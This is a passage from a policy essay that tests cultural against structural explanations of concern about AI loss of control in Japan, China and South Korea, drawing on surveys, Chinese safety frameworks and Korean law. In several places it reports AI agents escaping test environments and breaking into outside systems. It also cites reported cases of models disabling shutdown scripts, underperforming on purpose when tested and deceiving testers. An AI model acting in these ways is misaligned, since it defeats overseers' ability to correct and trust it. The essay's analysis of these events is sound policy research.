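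Government and industry then had good reasons to promote a friendlier picture. The industry ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, more than 22 million visitors could see about 100 robots cleaning, giving directions and minding children. The organisers put the old puppets at the entrance to the robot pavilion. The government's later Innovation 25 plan promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010).

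This history undermines the claim that a timeless attitude caused the policy, since policy partly shaped the attitude. It doesn't prove that officials created the affection, because Astro Boy was popular decades before the Expo, and promoters usually choose images that the public already likes.

Foreigners also contributed to the stereotype through techno-orientalism, the Western habit of imagining East Asia as technologically advanced but cold and less than fully human. David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the term in 1995, after Japan's economic rise had alarmed many Americans. In the film *Blade Runner*, Japanese advertisements loom over a ruined Los Angeles, and the novel *Neuromancer* opens among hackers and criminals in Chiba, near Tokyo. The cheerful story about robot-loving Japan uses much the same picture without the menace. Western audiences who already hold this picture may accept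 without much evidence that Asians don't fear AI, or that Asian developers are reckless by nature.

The stereotype can also affect the survey data. MacDorman and colleagues point out that people who are unsure of their own attitudes may repeat the popular view, and that the Japanese see themselves as a people friendly to robots. A Japanese respondent may therefore report liking robots and still feel uneasy when one turns her grandmother over in a hospital bed.

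### Comparing answers across countries

Even sincere answers may not mean the same thing in different countries, because people judge themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale runs from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) They imagine one country where the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall and another where he is 6 feet. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country feels tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second feels short. If a survey asked them both "Are you tall?", their answers would wrongly suggest that the first man was taller.

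Heine and colleagues found that experts on both regions agreed that East Asians put the group before the individual more than North Americans do, but the difference did not appear in questionnaires. The expected difference grew when the researchers told people whom to compare themselves with. It was also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds in the same country, who have more similar neighbours to compare themselves with, than between people in different countries.

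For AI, this means that a fairly worried person surrounded by very worried people may tick "not very nervous". The effect usually hides real differences, so it is a poor explanation for the large gap between Chinese and American optimism about AI products. It could explain why questionnaires about robots show so little difference between countries, but speed tests, in which people don't rate themselves against anyone, also showed little difference.

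Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, doubt that the effect is a serious problem. Using two large international surveys, they compared people's ratings of their own social and economic position with national wealth. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, the two should be unrelated, but respondents in richer countries consistently placed themselves higher. This is good evidence about status, but it may not carry over to AI, because most people have some idea whether their country is rich and little idea how nervous foreigners are about AI. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking for concrete answers, such as the percentage chance of a disaster or the amount of tax a respondent would pay to prevent one.

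### What culture can still explain

Cultural differences can still be real, and stereotypes about them are sometimes accurate. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that perceptions of a nation's conscientiousness matched behavioural and demographic signs of it, while the average of people's own ratings did not.

A defender of the cultural explanation can also avoid essentialism by measuring values person by person. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* cites an experiment in which individualist or collectivist values affected people's implicit attitudes to robots more than nationality did. If such values also predicted concern about loss of control within Japan and within the United States, that would support the cultural explanation much better than any comparison of the two countries can. The defender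 can also accept that culture changes, as it did in Japan between the menacing robots of the 1930s and Astro Boy in the 1950s, whatever the cause.

Culture may also shape how people describe a risk without determining when they notice it. Innovation 25 promised a life that was *anzen* (safe) and *anshin* (free from worry), and the second word concerns how people feel. A Japanese official who learns that AI agents have escaped a test might therefore write about reassuring the public, while an American colleague writes about defeating a threat, even if both heard the news on the same day and were equally alarmed.

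### Choosing interests afterwards

Structural explanations can be just as easy to fit to events after the fact as cultural ones, although "interests" sound more scientific than "values". If Singapore had ignored frontier AI, we could say that a small state without a frontier lab had nothing to gain from the subject. Since its government has instead asked for mandatory tests, we can say that a small state needs influence and protection. The catch-up inequality has a similar weakness, because we can make almost any decision look rational if we choose the cost of slowing down after seeing what a government decided.

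MacDorman and colleagues tested their hypotheses about attitudes but were less careful about structural causes. After finding few differences between the two groups of academics, they suggested that Japan had adopted robots for other reasons, including large companies' practice of retraining workers rather than dismissing them, which made automation less threatening. This is plausible, but if Japan had few robots, one could cite the same practice as the reason, since companies that cannot dismiss workers save little by replacing them. The researchers did not test any of the structural causes they listed, so these remain suggestions.

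### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test needs a prediction stated in advance, including what would count against it. This is difficult for July's incidents because anyone writing in December 2026 already knows roughly how governments reacted. The second-best method is to use only facts from before July, such as which governments could test a frontier model, to work out which governments should have changed most. Predictions about 2027 would be better. For instance, a defender of the structural explanation could name now the countries that will hire staff to test for loss of control if they gain access to unreleased models, and agree that the prediction has failed if those countries gain access but don't hire the staff.

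The test also has to include countries where concern did not grow. If researchers studied only Singapore and South Korea because concern grew there, anything the two share would look like a cause, including compulsory military service for men. To rule such things out, they need both countries where concern did not grow despite the supposed cause and countries where it grew without that cause.

The outcome also needs to be measured separately from the cause. It is circular to infer from a nation's low fear of AI that its people are at ease with machines, and then use that ease to explain the low fear. Surveys about family, religion and work could measure cultural values without mentioning AI. In structural explanations, a new AI safety institute can't count both as part of a country's position and as proof of its concern. Researchers could instead record which officials had access to a frontier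 model before July, and count how many people their governments later assigned to test whether humans can shut such models down.

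## China as a test of the cultural explanation

China is the hardest case for the claim that East Asian traditions keep people calm about AI. Confucianism began in China, and Buddhism reached Korea and Japan through China. Yet China has labs close to the frontier. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and acting as agents. In August 2026 one of them, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), said its GLM-5.3 model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

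Effective-altruist money is scarce in China. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list names no recipient recognisably based there, and a Chinese law in force since 2017 makes it hard for foreign foundations to support Chinese groups. So if concern about catastrophic AI risk grew in China, neither unfamiliar traditions nor foreign grants would probably be the reason. Communist Party rule complicates the comparison because it could affect attitudes to AI regardless of people's traditions or the quality of the country's models.

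### Predictions for China

If the cultural explanation is right, Chinese officials and researchers should have said little about loss of control in 2024 and only slightly more by late 2026. Their worries should also be mostly about relationships with machines, since Chinese respondents in the survey by Ge and colleagues stood out mainly for wanting a connection with AI.

If the argument from distance is right, concern should rise as a country's labs approach the frontier. China should have shown little concern before January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and Chinese developers drew near the American leaders, and more afterward, starting with engineers. If foreign models matter more than Chinese ones, the jump should come after April 2026, when Anthropic first shared Mythos with partners. If the argument from funding is right, few Chinese researchers should study catastrophic risk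 at all. Under the catch-up logic, a country in second place should reject limits on its own models but accept tests and monitoring that hardly slow development.

### Early warnings, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The phrase came directly after one about cybersecurity and used the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so it is largely unclear which dangers the Party had in mind.

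An AI safety framework from that September was much clearer. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has revised it every September since. The table draws on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) for the first two versions and on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

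| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence beforehand, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Adds that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and lists reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |

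An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and described a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The framework is not binding, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Researchers had started even earlier. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the six months before May 2024, or about 90 in total. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Some of the papers tested models for "power-seeking" or for help with biological and chemical misuse, and Concordia AI found that the work's relevance and quality had both increased substantially. About 90 papers is a small share of Chinese AI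 research, but it is more than one would expect from the funding argument.

The most detailed Chinese proposal came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* argued that capability and safety should advance together, and proposed "red lines" for extreme risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The yellow lines were meant to complement existing policies such as Anthropic's. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers.

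Under the framework, a developer first tests a model for dangerous capabilities. If the model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the suggested tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. If a government made these thresholds compulsory, they would be capability-restricting rules.

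The laboratory then applied the framework to existing models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

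China also set up a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and, unlike the English name, puts development before safety. In July the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

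### From Xi's speech to company tests

President Xi Jinping took up the subject in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that he warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. At the World AI Conference, held from 17 to 20 July, he used the term 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") about AI specifically, for the first time as far as Arcesati knows. He also called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the speech, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

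More practical measures came first. On 31 March a new standards group for AI safety held its first meeting, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", and the group's vice-chairs include officials from the police ministry's research institute and the national computer emergency team. In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

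On 14 September the government issued version 3.0 of the safety framework at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 called for research into shared rules on the "catastrophic risks" of AI. It described reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July.

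The same document makes innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety. The document would get 3 points for naming hazards but only 1 for duties on the scale that gave South Korea's law 7 points out of 12.

On the day the framework came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The catch-up logic predicts this combination, although the two statements look contradictory.

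Companies changed their practices last. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest Kimi model, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. In November, Concordia AI and Zhipu staff published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint proposal for managing the risks of models that anyone can download.

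### Evidence that concern is still limited

Much of this record comes from Concordia AI, which aims to reduce catastrophic risk and helped write two of the frameworks it reports on. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, warns that such groups amplify official promises and that outsiders should compare those promises with unresolved safety failures. Concordia AI's own *AI Safety in China* supports this caution, reporting that in May 2026 the group's monitoring project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

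Developers also have a poor record on disclosure. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks without publishing the results, so the figure probably understates how much testing the labs do, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance, and that the authorities care more about politically sensitive content than about catastrophic misuse.

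Many officials seem to think they could stop a dangerous system. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

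In an essay published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first, including deepfakes and foreign influence operations, and then cyber threats. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. On 21 September, China was not among the first signatories of the call for control of frontier AI, but neither was the United States.

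The best direct evidence about educated opinion is an April 2024 survey by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. They questioned 1,028 students, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, 7.5% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Half expected AI to eventually become more intelligent than people. Their greatest worry about AI was surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk.

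These students were close to the industry, since both universities have prominent generative AI programmes and safety research. But they were about as optimistic as the Chinese public, 78% of whom had given a similar answer to Ipsos in 2022, so being close to the industry had apparently not alarmed them much. Still, the survey took place before R1, Mythos and the July incidents, and the researchers did not ask students in other countries the same questions. Existential risk was also third on the students' list, so they were familiar with the idea. More recent polls of the general public still show China among the most optimistic countries about AI products.

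### Four readings of the change

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, attributes the shift to better Chinese models. When the models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, but they take it more seriously now that the models are approaching the frontier. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, similarly suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial interest in this view.

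An explanation based on China's own AI progress fits the events of 2026 well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the week of Xi's speech, and in August the model bypassed a British testing environment. But an explanation based on foreign progress also fits. Mythos had put AI safety back on the US-China agenda by May, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, and Chen's essay named Mythos as a danger to China's critical infrastructure.

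The earlier record is harder to explain by proximity. TC260 described self-replicating, power-seeking AI four months before DeepSeek released R1, and the academic papers came earlier still. If proximity were the cause, concern should also have spread from engineers at the labs to officials, but in China academics and regulators wrote about loss of control first and most companies followed. The companies may have been worried in private, and Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. But the Chinese professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought the country's AI firms cared mainly about profit.

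A small group of scientists with foreign contacts explains the early start better. In 2023 Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua, joined Hinton and other Western researchers in a paper warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zhou's career shows how such ideas could reach the state. His laboratory adapted the idea of thresholds from policies such as Anthropic's and wrote a framework around it, and within a year he was chairing an official standards group. This required contacts and Chinese research budgets rather than foreign grants. But according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the people who work on frontier risk appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. They could probably get a paragraph into a technical framework, but it is doubtful that they could get "loss of control" into Xi's speech without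 help.

Lee interprets China's debate as being about control and speed. The Party wants command over information, data and social order, and it is also aiming for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030. Arcesati adds that when Chinese officials call technology "controllable", they sometimes mean political control. This explains why officials found talk of human control acceptable and why so many rules concern content. But the Party wanted control just as much in 2020, so something else must have changed. A general wish for order is also a poor explanation for tests of self-replication or a passage about models that disable shutdown scripts.

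Other observers see diplomacy as the motive. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets Xi's speech as part of a competition with Washington to shape global rules, with China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation as a counterweight to American influence. The 2026 framework supports this reading, since TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese, less than two weeks before Xi visited Washington, where the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But diplomacy does not explain why China issued guidelines for its own agent developers or put police researchers on a standards committee. The diplomatic explanation would be much weaker if talks with the United States broke down and China kept expanding its tests.

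The most plausible account combines two of these causes. Scientists introduced the idea and gave it technical content in 2023 and 2024, and advances in both Chinese and American models made it a subject for the leadership in 2026. The Party's interest in control made the idea easier to accept, and diplomacy affected when officials talked about it. On this account, the cultural explanation is wrong about Chinese officials and researchers but still fits the public fairly well. The funding argument also needs correcting, because a state that funds its own laboratories can produce research on catastrophic risk without effective-altruist donors.

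### What culture still explains

Near the start of his speech in July, Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" An American president would probably have phrased the question differently, and it fits Ge and colleagues' finding about connection. A new regulation on companion chatbots also fits. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Both examples support the cultural explanation, which predicted worry about relationships, but the support is modest because California also passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

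Culture may also have influenced the tone. TC260 sorts dangers into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and those from its effects on society. It treats loss of control as another fault to manage, alongside biased data and unreliable chips. Where TC260 mentions it, human survival appears in a list with the rights of the public and national security. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that Chinese researchers also use different terms for self-improving AI, which leads many Westerners to underestimate China's progress on it.

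But a committee of cybersecurity engineers would probably write like this in any country. Some Chinese academics also signed the 2023 statement, written in English for an international audience, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The milder wording of Chinese official documents may therefore depend more on who writes them, and for whom, than on any tradition.

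## South Korea: from promoting AI to frontier safety institutions

South Korea's AI policy has changed much faster than its traditions could have. At the start of 2024, the country had no public body that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and no law on frontier models. Two years later it had both. The public doesn't seem to have become frightened first, since South Korea had the lowest share of adults worried about AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

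The order of events can therefore help to separate possible causes. If changing values drove policy, new institutions should follow a change in public mood. If the country's position drove it, they should instead follow a domestic model near the frontier, a dangerous foreign model, a grant or an international negotiation.

### From AlphaGo to a safety institute

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. Within days the government announced a fund of about 1 trillion won for AI research. Much of the country had followed the match, and the shock led officials to try to catch up with Google rather than to make safety policy.

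South Korea's government came to frontier safety through diplomacy. In November 2023 it agreed to co-host the summit after Bletchley, which it held with Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024. In their statement, the ministers named models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. President Yoon Suk Yeol said at the summit that South Korea would work to establish its own AI safety institute. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a week after the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco.

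Diplomacy is the most plausible cause of this step. A summit host needs something to announce, and a country without an institute could not have joined the network as an equal. Other explanations are weaker because no South Korean model was near the frontier, Anthropic would not share Mythos with partners for another 16 months, and the country's effective altruism group was tiny.

### The AI Basic Act

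The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials and lawmakers had worked on it for more than four years, so no single event explains it. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of their motives. Park, a law professor, is well informed but not neutral, since he advised the science ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and now has a position with the president's AI strategy council.

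In Park's account, the ministry inherited the habits of a telecommunications regulator and wanted authority over a technology that other agencies also hoped to control. Civic groups and the national human rights commission wanted EU-style protection of fundamental rights. They fought hardest against a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later, and lawmakers removed it. Officials were also in a hurry because South Koreans tend to blame the government after an accident that no law covered. This tendency, which one scholar calls "bashing culture", may have been a cultural pressure towards regulation.

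Article 32, on the safety of the most powerful systems, has a different origin. Park traces it to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", beginning with mass casualties from weapons. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Effective-altruist money may therefore have influenced South Korean law without going to any South Koreans. South Korea's drafters adopted the bill's idea of a computing threshold but not its definition of mass-casualty harm. The decree set the threshold at the bill's figure of 10²⁶ operations.

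Article 32 requires companies to assess risks, prepare for accidents and send the results to the science minister. These duties apply only if a system meets all three of the decree's conditions, on computing, technology and severity, as 김 explains in ZDNet Korea.

When the Act took effect, officials believed that no model in the world met these conditions (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). But Park cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. If those estimates are right, only the other two conditions can exclude these models. Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, would be much harder to exclude.

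South Korean models are far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July 2026 that domestic developers received support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Bae said that a model comparable to Mythos would require about 10,000 newer chips, costing 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 735 chips would need more than eight years to reach the threshold, while 10,000 would need less than eight months. Reaching the frontier would therefore probably also bring a South Korean developer under Article 32 for the first time.

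### Sovereign models and American restrictions

President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In August, the science ministry chose five teams to compete in building sovereign models, which are capable models that South Korean companies develop and control. In September, officials presented a draft decree for the AI Basic Act based on "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Both steps closely followed the arrival of a new government with an industrial goal, rather than a safety incident.

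In 2026 American policy became a more important trigger, though probably not for the safety institute's memorandum with OpenAI. The science ministry announced the memorandum on 17 June, only five days after Washington's order cut off foreign users of Mythos, which is a short time to negotiate an agreement. South Korea more likely wanted what other countries already had. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI already had such agreements with the United States, Britain and Japan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also planned to visit South Korea that month. Under the memorandum, the institute and OpenAI would help prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information for tests that suit the Korean language and society.

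The planned national security model has a much clearer link to the restrictions. The journalist Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that Bae presented it on 16 July at a briefing chaired by President Lee. Developers would train existing South Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities to find weaknesses in software. Public agencies would be the first to use the new model, before the end of the year. Bae's reasons were that attackers could use AI to exploit weaknesses easily and that South Korea depended on foreign providers. He presented the plan five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot explain the plan.

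### Bills and guidelines for agents

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Most dealt with subjects such as labelling, training data, workers' rights or children, but 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes three about safety and security:

- On 25 June, a group led by a member of the ruling Democratic Party proposed that companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance.
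- On 21 July, another Democratic group proposed compulsory security reviews before public bodies use AI.
- On 3 August, a group led by a member of the opposition People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The first bill came almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, so at least some lawmakers were already worried about agents. Only the third bill came after the disclosure, and its sponsors wrote about new threats from high-performance models, which could equally mean Mythos. That bill comes closest to a rule on catastrophic risk because it would regulate a model based on the harm it could do to the public, regardless of the task a company uses it for.

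The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which works under the science ministry, reacted more cautiously. In September it was updating its AI security guide to cover agents, with a checklist for companies and possibly controls for machines that AI operates. The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents the guide as a response to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. But KISA said the guide was not aimed specifically at high-performance models like the ones involved. The first edition dates from 2025, so the agency might have revised it anyway.

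Australia reacted more strongly, which makes the checklist look modest. 김 reports that the Australian government announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reports and a new regulator after OpenAI told it in September that AI agents had broken into a government website. The comparison supports the view that direct exposure to foreign models matters, since Australia had an intrusion of its own to investigate.

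### The safety institute after two years

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, said in an interview with 김 on 19 November 2026 that it had evaluated the safety of the sovereign models, helped to assess AI before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly used it, and studied the safety of agents with a research institute in Singapore. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports after an autumn visit that the institute tests recent South Korean and foreign models for cyberattack and national security risks and for autonomous behaviour. Few other official activities in South Korea are as close to the catastrophic-risk framing.

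Kim's first priority was access to models before their release. He said companies do not invite the institute to evaluate their models just because it wants to, so South Korea needs diplomacy and rules as well as skill. Five months after the memorandum with OpenAI, access was evidently still a problem. He had also asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks so that a failure could not spread to other systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment meant to prevent this.

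But most of Kim's examples were more ordinary. He wanted people to approve an agent's action before it deletes important files or spends money, and he wanted companies to keep records that show who was at fault. The institute plans to open a portal early in 2027 where the public can report harm from AI, and 80 volunteers have already started reporting errors and dangers. Kim did mention AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals when he explained why South Korea needs specialist testing companies, but in the same sentence as AI that gets teenagers addicted.

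The institute only advises companies and the government, which decide whether to release or restrict a model. Its capacity is also small, if the September headline was right that six people evaluate AI safety in the whole country.

Kim would also like South Korea to serve as a third-party evaluator of American and Chinese AI. In September he told 김 that South Korea would offer to do this if the two countries ever needed it, but he called the role only a hope until South Korea has the technology and skills. The United States had just proposed to China that they notify each other of serious AI incidents. Kim had already told British officials in August that his institute would take part in joint international evaluations. He thought that a control regime like the Non-Proliferation Treaty might eventually emerge for AI.

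### Which explanation predicted which step

An explanation predicts a step in the table below if someone who didn't know the outcome could have inferred from it that this kind of event would lead to this kind of policy. It only accommodates a step if it is equally compatible with the step happening or not happening.

| Step | What came just before | Predicted by | Accommodated by |
|---|---|---|---|
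| Safety institute, November 2024 | Seoul summit and first network meeting | Middle-power position | Exposure to foreign models |
| Article 32, December 2024 | Two summits and a Californian bill | Middle-power position, in part | Funding |
| Sovereign models and a softer decree, from August 2025 | New government with an industrial goal | Catch-up logic | Culture |
| OpenAI memorandum, June 2026 | Similar agreements with three countries | Middle-power position | Exposure to foreign models |
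| Security model, July 2026 | Mythos and the American restrictions | Exposure to foreign models, catch-up logic | Middle-power position |
| Bill on high-risk models, August 2026 | Mythos and OpenAI's disclosure | Exposure to foreign models | Middle-power position |
| KISA's guide, September 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | Exposure to foreign models | Catch-up logic, culture |
| Offer to evaluate other countries' AI, September 2026 | US-China talks on incidents | Middle-power position | Catch-up logic |

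None of these steps followed a visible change in public values, a grant to a South Korean group or a domestic model close to the threshold. The last point counts against the version of the distance argument that says a country's own labs create concern. The institute opened before the sovereign programme began, so officials were preparing to test powerful models before the country had a plan to build them.

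The middle-power explanation fits the evidence well partly because almost any international activity can bring a country influence. But it doesn't explain why South Korea is missing from the published lists for the September call and the Paris Declaration, both of which offered the influence the country supposedly wanted.

The cultural explanation accounts for some of the content of these steps, but it did not predict the timing of any of them. It implied that officials would treat dangerous AI mostly as a faulty product, and a complaints portal and a checklist for companies fit that view. But a consumer-protection agency in any country might produce the same things, and the explanation doesn't predict an isolated facility for testing agents.

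### The case that little changed

A sceptic could still argue that South Korean policy is about industry. When the Act took effect, the science ministry wrote that the law "focuses on industry promotion" (quoted by Park). The law's stated purposes include national competitiveness as well as human rights and quality of life, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). According to an analysis from the privacy association IAPP, the government added "strategy" to the name of the law's central oversight committee, which suggests more interest in growth than in supervision.

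Enforcement is weak too. For at least a year, the ministry will not generally investigate or fine companies, though the US International Trade Administration lists exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". After this grace period, a company pays a fine only if it ignores an order, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300). Bae estimates that the hardware for a frontier model costs about 350 million won per chip, more than ten times the maximum fine.

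Spending also supports the sceptic. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that a member of the National Assembly obtained from the science ministry:

| Science ministry's planned AI spending, 2027 | Amount (won) | Increase on 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and infrastructure | 6.149 trillion | 116% |
| Safety and trust | 27.4 billion | 36% |

The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. This exaggerates the neglect, because chips cost far more than evaluators do. Without one 3.85 trillion won purchase of GPU servers, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. But the safety budget is still small, at about $19 million, and it also has to cover deepfakes and ethics. Japan's latest supplementary budget for its safety institute alone is three times as large.

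At the October seminar, officials still ranked capability above slowing down, and the press mostly shared their priorities. Two days after Amodei's essay, 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* proposed "safe acceleration", partly because safety might become a new basis for competition. The same newspaper's series on AI safety began with AI that acts on its own and included an instalment on whether humans can control it. According to 정, the series ended with a panel that treated safety and trust as a way to sell South Korean AI abroad.

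The sceptic's case has limits, though, because South Korea now has a legal basis for supervising frontier models that it lacked in 2024, even if it has hardly used it. Civic groups called the draft decree's regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The ministry then rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025). A bill to postpone enforcement for three years also failed.

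### Catastrophe, cyberattack or dependence

Most of the growing concern in South Korea is about cyberattack and dependence on foreign AI. The security model addresses both, and KISA's guide covers how companies can use agents safely. Bae's most alarming remark, in July, was that frontier models were "almost like nuclear weapons". He was explaining why governments would try to control them and why South Korea needed its own, not warning that they might kill millions of people.

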